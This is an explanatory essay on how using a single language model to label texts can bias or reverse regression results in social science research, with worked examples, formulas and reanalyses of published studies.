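# How the choice of one language model affects research built on its outputs

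## Language-model pipelines and the ways a study can depend on one model

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces a written answer to a written request. Researchers in political science, psychology, economics and neighbouring fields use these models to turn text into data. They send speeches, news articles or social media posts to a model, ask the same question about each one, and analyse the answers with ordinary statistics. A research procedure of this kind is a language-model pipeline. A label is the category or score that a person or a model gives to a text. *AI and Research Methods* (2026) lists six uses of language models in political science, with annotation (labelling) and measurement first. The list also includes "silicon sampling", in which the model answers survey questions in place of human respondents.

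When a single model labels every text in a study, its mistakes can affect the whole dataset, and the published finding may then depend on the model as well as the texts. This is less of a risk when several people label the texts by hand, because one coder's misreading of a rule usually affects only part of the data.

### From human coders to language models

For a long time the standard way to label texts was to train research assistants on a codebook, a written set of rules for each category. Puschmann and Meyer (2026) recount in *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* that, until the late 2010s, most automated methods treated a text as an unordered collection of words. Some counted words from a fixed list, and others trained a classifier, a program that learns from hand-labelled examples which words go with which category. Word lists carried over badly from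 one setting to another, and a classifier trained on newspapers did poorly on social media posts. Classifiers also needed large hand-labelled training sets, which many researchers could not afford, whereas a language model needs only a written instruction.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) provided the best-known early support for using language models to label text in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They had trained political science students, paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, label 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same codebook. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant to a subject, what its topic was and which side it took. The model's labels matched the trained students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers' labels did.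 Each of the model's labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

The comparison by Gilardi and colleagues was narrower than its later reputation suggests. It compared the model with crowd workers, whose quality other researchers already doubted, and measured accuracy only on texts that two trained students had labeled the same way. Even on those texts, the model's accuracy in judging relevance ranged from 59% to 83% across the four datasets. Two runs of the model gave the same label 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained students, but this agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the model can make the same mistake in both runs.

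Social scientists' use of generative AI grew quickly afterwards. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of social science articles using it rose by 500% from 2023 to 2024, though their broad keyword search covered every kind of use. They counted 10 such papers at the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association in 2023 and more than 100 a year later.

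The practice was still rare in the most selective journals in 2025. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight flagship journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 separate measurement tasks, of which 47 involved labelling and three involved simulating survey respondents. Because of publication delays, the count trails what researchers were doing at the time. Desai and colleagues rated the measurements as highly central to the paper's claims in 38 of the 50 tasks.

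### One study, from speeches to a published claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Conservative MPs in Britain take right-wing economic positions in their speeches more often than Labour MPs do. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested a similar hypothesis on sentences from the two parties' manifestos. The researcher has several thousand speeches and knows each speaker's party, but the data don't record the economic position taken in each speech, so the pipeline has to supply it.

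She begins by writing a prompt, the instruction that goes to the model with each speech. It has to convey what a right-wing economic position is, including whether a call for a balanced budget or a complaint about the price of petrol counts as one. Many published prompts leave such matters open. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers named their concept in a word or short phrase without defining it; in one, they asked the model whether a post was offensive without explaining what "offensive" meant. When the prompt leaves a case open, the model's training determines whether it counts, and another model's training may lead to a different result. This is the first point at which the model's behaviour affects the study, before any label exists.

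Next she picks the model. She can use a proprietary model only through its provider's service, and the provider can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set in training) she can download, so she can store and rerun it even if its training data are secret. *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) weighs the merits and limits of proprietary models. In the flagship journals, OpenAI's models were the most common choice. Papers often gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which covers many versions. They mostly justified the choice by the model's reputation or its success in other studies, neither of which shows that it can recognise a right-wing economic position in a parliamentary speech.

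She also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The model, version, prompt, settings and rule for reading the answer together make up the configuration. Software can then apply one configuration to an entire archive. For example, GABRIEL, a toolkit described in OpenAI's *Scaling social science research*, scores each of thousands or millions of documents on the same question.

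The model returns its answers as text, which may be the single word "right", a sentence about the speaker's view of taxation, or a refusal to comment on a politician. It can also give different answers for the same speech on different runs, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, treat any single run as one draw from a distribution of possible outputs.

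Researchers need a rule for turning these answers into categories. Baumann and colleagues cut each answer off at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and searched it for a valid category name. Other researchers take whichever category the model gives the highest probability. Only 4 of the 27 flagship papers reported how they did this step. Researchers also need a rule for unusable answers. One paper dropped the texts that had set off a content filter, while another repeated the request until the model produced a number. Dropping texts is harmless if they resemble the rest. But if speeches about immigrants on welfare draw more refusals, and one party gives more of those speeches, the researcher unintentionally removes part of that party's record.

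She now has a column of ones and zeros and can run a regression. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is logistic regression,

logit(P(y = 1)) = α + βx

where y is 1 if the label is "right-wing", x is 1 for a Conservative speaker and 0 for a Labour one, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient β is the gap between the parties on that scale. It is the downstream estimate, the quantity the study reports. Nothing in the equation marks y as the product of a model. The usual standard error shrinks as the number of speeches grows, however many of the labels are wrong, so a large archive can give a precise-looking estimate from poor labels. If β is positive and statistically significant, the paper reports that Conservative members take right-wing economic positions more often, and the claim enters the literature as a statement about politicians.

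### Checking the labels

The usual safeguard is to have people label a sample of the same texts, which produces the human reference labels. In an invented example, coders read 200 of the speeches, 100 from each party, and find right-wing economic positions in 40. The model correctly flags 30 of those 40 and wrongly flags 20 of the other 160.

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference: 170 of 200, or 85%. That sounds better than it is, because a program that answered "not right-wing" every time would reach 80%. The F1 score, which also runs from 0 to 1, guards against this by balancing missed cases against false alarms. It combines precision, the share of flagged speeches that deserved the flag (30 of 50, or 0.60), with recall, the share of deserving speeches that the model flagged (30 of 40, or 0.75):

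F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, human or otherwise, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define it as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the coders and the model disagree on 15% of speeches. Two labels drawn at random from the pooled 400 would differ about 35% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.35, or about 0.57.

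All these figures use human labels as the standard, but those labels can be wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that two trained coders using the same codebook will produce different labels, and they cite an audit that found errors in an average of at least 3.3% of the labels across ten widely used machine-learning test sets. When a model and a coder disagree, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings.

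Nakamura and colleagues looked for signs of the last of these. They took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts for each, and had 13 models and three human coders label them from the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and the models disagreed with each other most on texts that also divided the humans. The human labels were perhaps not as good as they could have been, since the coders were the three authors, who worked without discussing hard cases and mostly from codebooks reconstructed from the articles. Still, the result makes it hard to count every mismatch with a human label as the model's mistake.

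### Error, distortion and dependence

The estimate depends on which speeches the model got wrong, and an 85% accuracy score doesn't show that. Random error is labelling error unrelated to the true label or to any variable in the study, like a typing slip that could affect any speech's label. Systematic error varies with the true label, the group a text comes from, or some other variable in the study. Puschmann and Meyer cite research on social media posts about the war in Ukraine in which language models labelled posts "neutral" more often than human coders did.

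Three models could each miss 10 right-wing speeches and wrongly flag 20 others. They would have the same accuracy, F1 and alpha, and would differ only in how those 30 mistakes are split between the two parties.

| Source of labels | Conservative speeches labelled right-wing (of 100) | Labour speeches labelled right-wing (of 100) | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference labels | 28 | 12 | 16 points |
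| Model A | 30 | 20 | 10 points |
| Model B | 33 | 17 | 16 points |
| Model C | 41 | 9 | 32 points |

Discussions of language models in research often confuse three questions: whether a model makes errors, whether those errors distort a particular estimate, and whether they could distort a different one. All three models here make errors equally often. Model B's errors don't distort the estimated gap between the parties, because they happen to add five speeches to each party's total. Model A's errors shrink the gap, and Model C's double it. Model B's errors could still badly distort other estimates from the same speeches. For example, the overall share of right-wing speeches is 25% by Model B's labels but 20% by the coders' labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that even experienced researchers often underestimate how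 labelling error affects later analysis.

A study depends on the choice of model only if another model would have distorted the estimate differently. A researcher who happened to pick Model A would report a gap of 10 points, and one who picked Model C would report 32, even though both used the same speeches and could show a reviewer the same validation scores.

A study's result can be distorted even if it doesn't depend on which model the researcher chose. Suppose that every available model labels a speech right-wing whenever the speaker quotes an opponent's slogan about tax cuts in order to mock it. This is a shared error, meaning one that several models make on the same items. Every model would give the same wrong gap, so switching models wouldn't reveal the error. A model-specific error, which one model makes and comparable models do not, shows up when the researcher changes models. If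 two models give clearly different gaps for the same speeches and the same definition, at least one gap is wrong.

Repeating the original analysis also does not show whether a finding depends on the choice of model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera distinguish replicability, where the same data, code and model return the same results, from robustness, where the same data analysed with other reasonable models, versions or prompts lead to similar findings. Model C's 32-point gap would be replicable if the model returned it on every run, whether or not other models found a similar gap. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that a stable measure can still be biased.

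Argyle and colleagues make a related distinction among the reasons a model may fail at a task. The task may be beyond any current language model, or only beyond the one in use. The failure may also come from the prompt, or from later training that makes a model refuse or soften some answers. Trying other models is the right response if the chosen one is the problem, but the researcher needs a different tool if no model can do the task. Argyle and colleagues caution against treating one model's failure under one prompt as evidence about language models in general.

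### What the methods literature recommends

Baumann and colleagues searched five databases in March 2025 and narrowed 1,592 results to 93 papers that tested language models on social science labelling or advised on their use. Of these, 85 (91.4%) recommended language models for labelling, at least under some conditions, and 8 advised against them. More than 80% of the papers used OpenAI's GPT models, so the evidence behind the recommendations comes disproportionately from one company's products. About three quarters of the studies covered only English text.

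Of the 85 papers that recommended language models, 48 (56.5%) disregarded validation, the step of checking whether the labels are good. This figure is not an estimate for applied studies, because the 93 papers are benchmarks and guides, and the search excluded those with fewer than three citations a year. Desai and colleagues give a better estimate for applied work, with no validation reported for 8 of the 50 tasks in flagship journals. Some of the reported checks were limited, and in one case the human-labelled sample was 50 posts out of 68,000.

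Most of these checks compare one model's labels with a reference, which helps show whether the model makes errors. The effect of those errors on the study's estimate gets far less attention. Baumann and colleagues found that only four of the 93 papers explicitly mentioned the risk of false conclusions in the later statistical analysis.

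## How labelling errors change an estimated effect

When a researcher runs a regression on a model's labels, the coefficient combines the effect she wants to estimate with any pattern in the model's errors. How they combine depends on whether the label is the outcome, which the regression tries to explain, or an explanatory variable, which might account for the outcome. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, cite a study that labelled the tone of political advertisements and used it as the outcome, to analyse how politicians change their tone between online and offline advertising. They also cite researchers who labelled whether online posts accused local Chinese officials of corruption, to study how far censors suppress such complaints. In that kind of study, the label can be an explanatory variable.

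### When the label is the outcome

The model's label can be written as the true label plus an error:

ŷ = y + e

If labels are 1 or 0, then e is 0 when the model is right, 1 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed case. Suppose the true labels follow y = α + βx + u, where x is 1 for one group of texts and 0 for the other, and u averages zero in each group. In this linear regression β is simply the gap between the groups' true rates. A regression of the model's labels on x estimates, in a large sample,

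β + Cov(x, e) / Var(x)

The added term is the slope the researcher would get if she could regress the errors on x. With two groups, it equals the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024, revised 2025) state more generally in *Large Language Models* that, with any number of explanatory variables, each coefficient is off by the corresponding coefficient from a regression of the errors on the same variables.

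Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, give the condition for an unbiased regression as E[e | x] = 0, meaning that the error must average zero at every value of the explanatory variables. The model can make mistakes, but its false positives and false negatives must cancel within each group. Even if they don't, the slope, which is the estimated gap between the groups, stays correct when the model overstates the share of positives by the same amount in both groups, because the excess goes into the intercept.

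Labelling errors can bias an estimated effect even when they cancel across the whole dataset. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where a model scores one group δ/2 too high and the other δ/2 too low. The average error is zero, but the estimated slope is off by δ.

Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* that a true 1 can only be mislabelled as a 0, and vice versa. The direction of each error therefore depends on the true label, even if the errors occur at random. Suppose a model finds a share r of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the other texts, with the same r and f in both groups. A group with true rate p then has a labelled rate of rp + f(1 − p), so the reported gap between the groups is (r − f) times the true gap. A model that flips 15% of labels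 at random has r = 0.85 and f = 0.15, so it reduces a real gap of 20 points to 14. If the real gap is zero, the expected gap in the labels is also zero. Equal error rates across groups can therefore weaken a real difference, but only unequal rates can systematically create a false one.

### A false gap from a model that is 92% accurate

In an invented example, a researcher compares two groups of 5,000 texts, and 20% of the texts in each group are true cases. Model A finds 90% of the true cases in group 1 but only 70% in group 2, perhaps because the writers in group 2 express the idea less directly. In both groups, it wrongly flags 5% of the texts that are not true cases.

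| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases that Model A finds | 900 | 700 |
| False alarms | 200 | 200 |
| All texts that Model A flags | 1,100 (22%) | 900 (18%) |

Model A reports a gap of 4 percentage points where none exists. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 5,000 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 5,000) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 points, which puts the false gap about five standard errors from zero. Researchers usually call a result significant at about two.

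The model makes 800 mistakes in 10,000 labels, so it is 92% accurate, and its F1 score is 0.80. It gets the overall rate of 20% exactly right because its 400 misses and 400 false alarms cancel across the dataset. They don't cancel within each group, so the average error is +2 points in group 1 and −2 points in group 2, and the 4-point difference is the false gap.

Model B has the reverse pattern. It finds 70% of the true cases in group 1 and 90% in group 2, which gives reported rates of 18% and 22%. Its accuracy, F1 score and overall rate are identical to Model A's, but group 2 now appears to have the higher rate. The two models can give these opposite results, each about five standard errors from zero, even when 96% of their labels match. This happens if they have the same false positives and the 700 true cases that one model finds in a group are all among the 900 that the other finds, so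 that their labels differ on only 400 texts.

Collecting more texts makes the false finding look firmer:

| Texts per group | Reported gap | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 points | 2.5 points | −1.0 to 9.0 |
| 5,000 | 4 points | 0.8 points | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| 50,000 | 4 points | 0.25 points | 3.5 to 4.5 |

The true gap of zero lies inside the interval only in the smallest study, which is too imprecise to report anything.

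The same errors can hide a real difference. If the true rate in group 2 were 26%, Model A would flag about 22% of the texts in each group, and the researcher would conclude that the groups were alike.

The researcher could discover the problem by comparing the model's labels with human reference labels separately in each group. Statistical corrections that use human-labelled samples start from this comparison. But a small sample may not be enough. If coders read 100 texts from each group, they will find about 20 true cases in each, of which Model A will have caught about 18 in group 1 and 14 in group 2. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so she might reasonably dismiss it.

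Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy does not generally protect an estimate from bias. If a researcher knows only that a model's labels never stray far from the correct ones, she can set an upper limit on the bias but can't rule it out. Only a model that reproduces the intended measurement on every text is safe for every regression someone might run. Egami and Shin warn that bias can be substantial even when accuracy is above 90%, because the errors tend to be related to other variables in the analysis.

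### When the label is the explanatory variable

Suppose instead that a researcher wants to know whether remote jobs pay more. She has each job's salary and uses a model to label each advertisement as remote or not. Her regression compares the average pay of the flagged jobs with the average pay of the rest, so every labelling mistake puts a job into the wrong comparison group. If the mistakes have nothing to do with pay, the reported gap is

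(1 − c₁ − c₀) × the true gap

where c₁ is the share of flagged jobs that are not remote and c₀ is the share of unflagged jobs that are. The mistakes make the two groups more alike, and the gap shrinks towards zero. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, traces the result to work by the economist Dennis Aigner in 1973.

The shrinkage can be large even when mistakes are very rare. In an invented set of 10,000 advertisements, 200 are for remote jobs. A model finds 180 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 9,800, or 0.5%. Its labels are 99.3% accurate, but the 49 false alarms make up 21% of the 229 flagged jobs, and the estimated pay gap is 22% too small. If the researcher used these labels as the outcome instead, and the error rates were the same in every group, the estimated gap would shrink by only about 10%. For labels used as an explanatory variable, Christensen and colleagues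 cite evidence that classifiers with error rates below 1% can bias regression coefficients substantially.

Scores on a scale can be wrong without being reversed, so errors in them affect estimates slightly differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* illustrates this with a simulated regression of student performance on how specific the students' goals were. The true slope was 0.50, and the estimate from error-free data was 0.49. When every specificity score was one unit too high, the estimated slope stayed at 0.49 and only the intercept changed. Random error in the scores reduced the estimated slope to 0.29.

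So far the mistakes have been unrelated to pay. But a language model labels a job by reading its advertisement, which also describes the job's duties and seniority, and whatever makes an advertisement hard to label may also go with higher pay. Farahat examined this in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a model with 7 billion parameters had labelled as remote or not. The estimated pay premium for remote jobs was 0.086 log points (about 9%) with the model's labels, and 0.14 log points (about 15%) after Farahat corrected the labels with an audit.

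The model almost never labelled an on-site job remote, so a researcher who checked a sample of the postings labelled remote would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch postings that announced remote work at the top of a short text and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. Employers tend to write longer postings for better-paid jobs. Among otherwise similar postings, the remote jobs the model missed paid about 8 log points more than those it caught. The misses therefore lowered average pay among the jobs labelled remote and raised it among the rest.

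In the tenth of postings where remote work was rarest, Farahat found a true pay gap of 0.42 log points, using the employers' own record of which jobs were remote. Mixing remote and non-remote jobs would by itself have reduced the estimate to 0.25. The flagged group was also missing well-paid remote jobs, which lowered the estimate to 0.11. The apparent false alarms had a small opposite effect, raising it to 0.14, a third of the true gap.

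In a further test across the whole dataset, Farahat kept the number of misses the same but picked the missed jobs at random, and about two thirds of the bias disappeared. Most of the bias therefore came from which jobs the model missed, and less from how many. The study covers one dataset and one small model. Its reference labels also depend partly on another language model, because Claude did the first reading of the audited postings, although Farahat made or reconciled every decision.

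The uncorrected 95% confidence interval covered the corrected coefficient in none of 200 resamples. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can happen. Under its assumptions, labelling error shifts the estimate but leaves the usual standard error correct, so the interval has the right width but is centred on the wrong value. Researchers who worry about machine-made variables have mostly worried about the standard errors rather than this shift. The paper also reanalyses job advertisements labelled by a highly accurate classifier, built on a language model and trained on thousands of human labels. For most occupations, the uncorrected estimate of the link between remote work and wages fell outside the corrected interval.

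Random error in an explanatory variable tends to make the estimated effect too small. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) reanalyses two studies and finds a larger effect in both after correcting for error. One, of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, found fewer reactions to speeches whose language was more typical of women's topics. The other examined companies' political risk and their spending on poverty relief. Both relied on topic models and similar methods that predate large language models, so the results support the general statistical point but don't test language-model labels. Labelling errors can also make an estimated effect too large. If Farahat's model had missed the worst-paid remote jobs, it could have overstated the pay gap.

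### Yang and Wang's simulation

Yang and Wang used a simulation to compare random with systematic error in an outcome. They imagined a researcher checking whether a new antibiotic causes more rashes and allergic reactions than an older drug. The outcome is whether a patient's notes mention such a reaction, and a language model reads the notes. Yang and Wang generated 10,000 patients from the equation

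logit(P(y = 1)) = −1 + x₁ + x₂

where x₁ is 1 for patients on the new drug and x₂ is a control variable. The true effect of the drug on this scale is therefore 1.0. Three artificial annotators then labelled the patients. Annotator 1 flipped 15% of labels at random. Annotator 2 missed 25% of the true reactions among patients on the new drug and 1% among the others. Annotator 3 missed 3% on the new drug and 30% among the others. The shares in the table follow approximately from these settings, and the accuracies and estimates are those that Yang and Wang report.

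| Source of labels | Accuracy | Reactions labelled, new drug | Reactions labelled, older drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 (true value) |
| Annotator 1 | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Annotator 2 | 93.6% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Annotator 3 | 93.8% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the estimate closest to the true effect. Its error was also the easiest to interpret, because randomly flipped labels pull an estimate towards zero. Annotators 2 and 3 were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

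Yang and Wang chose these error patterns themselves, so the simulation shows what can happen but not how real models behave. To study real models, they first compared existing answers to two benchmarks, which are tests developers use to compare models. These were MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions across 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Among models that answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, any two disagreed on between 16% and 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and between 17% and 32% of the GPQA questions. Every model received fixed prompts and chose its words without randomness, so the differences did not come from random variation between runs.

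Given these figures, similar scores are weak evidence that two models are interchangeable. The figures don't show a bias in research, because exam questions don't belong to groups that a study would compare, such as treatment groups or political parties. The disagreement rate also includes cases where two models choose different wrong answers, and it doesn't measure how often they choose the same wrong answer. Still, the rate is far higher than the 4% that was enough to reverse the result in the two-group example.

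### Two published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. They left the texts and regressions unchanged.

In one trial, James Kim and colleagues tested MORE, a literacy programme that taught science and social studies topics to help young pupils build vocabulary and write arguments. The trial included 5,494 first- and second-graders in 30 American elementary schools. Reach Every Reader's *Benefits of the MORE Content Literacy Approach Extend Across Grades* (2021) reports that the researchers randomised whole schools. Trained raters scored the pupils' essays with a detailed rubric, and the estimated effect on social studies essays was 0.44.

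Scores from all eight language models also gave a positive and statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. The largest was 84% above the smallest, and all eight were below the estimate from human scores. For science essays, the estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22. Any of the models would have led to the same conclusion about whether the programme worked, but the choice of model could have mattered a good deal to a school district weighing the programme against its cost.

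Randomisation doesn't protect a trial from this problem. It makes the two groups of pupils alike before the lessons begin, but the model labels what they write afterwards. If the lessons change the pupils' vocabulary or how they set out an argument, and the model gives too little credit for those changes, its errors will be correlated with the treatment.

Random noise in the scores could explain some of the shortfall. Researchers usually express effect sizes in standard deviations of the outcome, and noise increases that standard deviation, which makes the effect look smaller. But if noise were the only cause, the models that agreed best with the human raters would tend to produce the largest effects, and they didn't. Gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but produced a rather modest effect. Gemma-3-27B produced the largest effect with a correlation of 0.65.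 Choosing the model with the highest correlation would therefore not have given a researcher the estimate closest to the human raters' estimate.

The other study was about economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal had argued that the network credits Russian officials for good news and blames outside forces for bad news. Crowd workers had judged whether each item attributed the news to Russian officials. Based on their labels, the probability of such attribution was about 0.24 higher for good news than for bad.

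Some models reproduced this result, including Gpt-oss-20B and Gpt-oss-120B. Two of the eight, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, reversed the sign, so a researcher using their labels would have reported that the network tied Russian officials to bad news more often than to good. Pairs of annotators labelled between 29% and 66% of the news items differently, and Gemma-3-27B and Gpt-oss-120B differed on half of them. Estimates also varied widely when Yang and Wang repeated the analysis for attribution to Vladimir Putin, foreign governments and foreign economies.

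Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human result in the literacy trial but reversed the human result in the television study. It is therefore risky to choose a model because it did well in someone else's research, a common justification in the flagship-journal papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed.

### Objections to the evidence

The human reference labels in the two studies may be wrong, so the difference between a model's estimate and the original one may reflect errors in those labels as well as the model's bias. In Farahat's audit, for example, the reference was the employer's record. When the model called a job remote and the record did not, the text of the posting supported the model 86% of the time.

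But this objection doesn't explain the differences among the models. All eight scored the same essays under the same rubric, and Yang and Wang ran the same regression on each model's scores. The programme's effect on that measure can't be both 0.19 and 0.35, whatever the human raters did. Sampling of pupils doesn't explain the difference, because the pupils were the same each time.

A deeper version of the objection is that some texts have no single correct label. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, argue that complete agreement is unrealistic for many psychological concepts, even among trained coders. They propose having two new human annotators label a sample using the instructions given to the model. If the annotators also depart from the reference labels, some of the model's mismatches probably reflect an ambiguous task. The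 paper's formula attributes a share h/(h + m) of the model's errors to the task, where h and m are the human and model error rates. This share is more a convention than a measurement, because it is one half whenever people and the model err equally often, whether or not they mislabel the same texts.

Ambiguity may well explain part of the Russian result. Credit to officials in a news item is often only implied, so two models could label the same item differently and both labels could be defensible. The reversed sign would then reflect a slightly different question more than a mistake. The finding would still depend on the model, because the model, not the researcher, would have determined which question the study answered. Ludwig and colleagues consider defining the concept as whatever a particular model returns, which removes labelling error by definition. The resulting claim would be about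 that model's output, and they ask what anyone would have learned if 60% of models and prompts gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one.

Yang and Wang acknowledge that they redid only two studies. Two cases can show that changing the model can reverse a published result, but they are very little evidence of how often it would. Ludwig and colleagues tested two more datasets. In the first, five models labelled financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for the company, with nine prompts each, and the researchers used the labels to explain later stock returns. In the second, four models labelled the policy topic of 10,000 bills in the US Congress, and the researchers related the topic to facts about each bill's sponsor. The estimates varied widely in both datasets, and for the headlines they sometimes changed sign. Coders who had trained for a full academic quarter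 had also labelled the bills. In repeated samples of 5,000 bills, most combinations of model, prompt and regression gave substantially biased estimates compared with those from the coders' labels. Ludwig and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the model, so not all of this variation comes from the choice of model.

Another objection is that the best models might agree with one another. *Benchmark Illusion* describes its eight models in the main text as a mix of open-source and commercial ones, but its appendix states that Yang and Wang downloaded all of them from Hugging Face, a public repository, so the reanalyses include no proprietary model. Ludwig and colleagues used only proprietary models from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. These too were mostly older or smaller versions, so neither study tests the strongest systems now available. Among the downloaded models, size did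 not reliably predict the outcome. Gpt-oss-20B reproduced the Russian finding, while the larger Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it.

More accurate models reduce the possible error in an estimated effect. With two groups of equal size and labels of 1 and 0, the average error in a group can't exceed the share of its labels that are wrong, so the error in the estimated gap can't exceed twice the overall error rate. An estimate from a model that is 92% accurate could be wrong by up to 16 points, and one from a model that is 99% accurate by up to 2 points. The second model is good enough for an effect of 20 points, but many effects in social science are much smaller. Researchers also use language models because they can label very large archives, where even a small false gap can be statistically significant. With 50,000 texts in each group and a true rate of 20% in both, a false gap of 2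 points would be about eight standard errors from zero.

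## Definitions, cues, memory and refusals as sources of systematic error

A language model's errors may fall unevenly across groups because the model applies a different definition from the researcher's, responds to a cue such as a party's name, has memorized the text or learned about later events in training, or refuses to answer. Any of these can vary between models, because developers use training texts with different contents and cutoff dates and set different rules about what a model should refuse to discuss.

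### Definitions that differ from the codebook

A codebook for toxic language might count any abuse, or only attacks on someone's race, religion or another protected trait. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of a player telling another "you are awful at this", which could count as toxic in a study of online games but not in a study of hate speech. The texts a model trains on use the word "toxic" in both senses, and the model may tend to apply one even when the codebook specifies the other. Suppose a researcher counts any abuse and compares game chat with news comments. If the model tends to count only attacks on protected traits, it will miss more of the abuse in game chat than in news comments, because players mostly insult one another's skill. Game chat will then look more civil than it is.

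In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the study behind that summary, the same researchers had nine models each label 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, drawn from social media, game chat, news comments and an online forum. Each dataset had its own definition of what was toxic, hateful or offensive. The models averaged 80.3% accuracy when the prompt gave only the category's name, and 82.0% when it also gave the dataset's definition. Across all the prompts that added definitions, worked examples or both, the models corrected 34.8% of the errors they had made with the name alone. They corrected only 20.8% of those errors when they had originally reported more than 90% confidence in the label.

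Some of these errors may persist because the human reference labels are wrong. If a coder mislabelled a post, the model's "error" was correct and no definition should change it. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce bias in the human labels. All nine models still corrected fewer than half their errors, so biased labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

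The researchers also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and scored how closely the answer resembled each dataset's definition. On the same dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 after removing differences between datasets, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.62. Having a closer definition may improve labeling, but a generally more capable model might also be better at both explaining and labeling, without one causing the other.

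When Casanova and colleagues gave models the wrong definition, borrowed from another dataset, the models' labels did change. With narrow definitions, the models flagged too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and with the broadest they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it didn't reveal the mismatch. The borrowed definitions changed only 9% to 23% of the labels. This is consistent with the low correction rate if a definition mainly affects borderline cases and not those the model is confident about. A prompt without a definition leaves the borderline cases to the model's own interpretation of the concept.

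Casanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, because changing the definition changed accuracy by 17 points and changing the model changed it by only 5. The comparison is rather uneven, because the 17 points match the spread on one dataset, Fox News comments, between definitions written for other purposes, whereas the 5 points are an average. Both figures also describe accuracy, and two equally accurate models can still give opposite gaps between groups.

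There is evidence that a definition can control the result more fully. In a validation study for GABRIEL, the OpenAI toolkit, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026, *GPT as a Measurement Tool*) had GPT write 3,000 posts about clean energy, landscapes or wildlife, and then rate how "pro environment" each was from 0 to 100. Without a definition, the wildlife posts averaged 85. When the definition covered only support for clean energy, they averaged 6, while the clean-energy posts stayed at 93. But these definitions separated one subject from another, which is easier than deciding how rude a remark must be to count as toxic.

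Open-ended interviews are harder to label, because the categories are subtle and the speakers may be unlike the people who wrote most of the training text. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 transcripts. Ashwin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 detailed instructions and four worked examples for each category, and asked them to explain each label.

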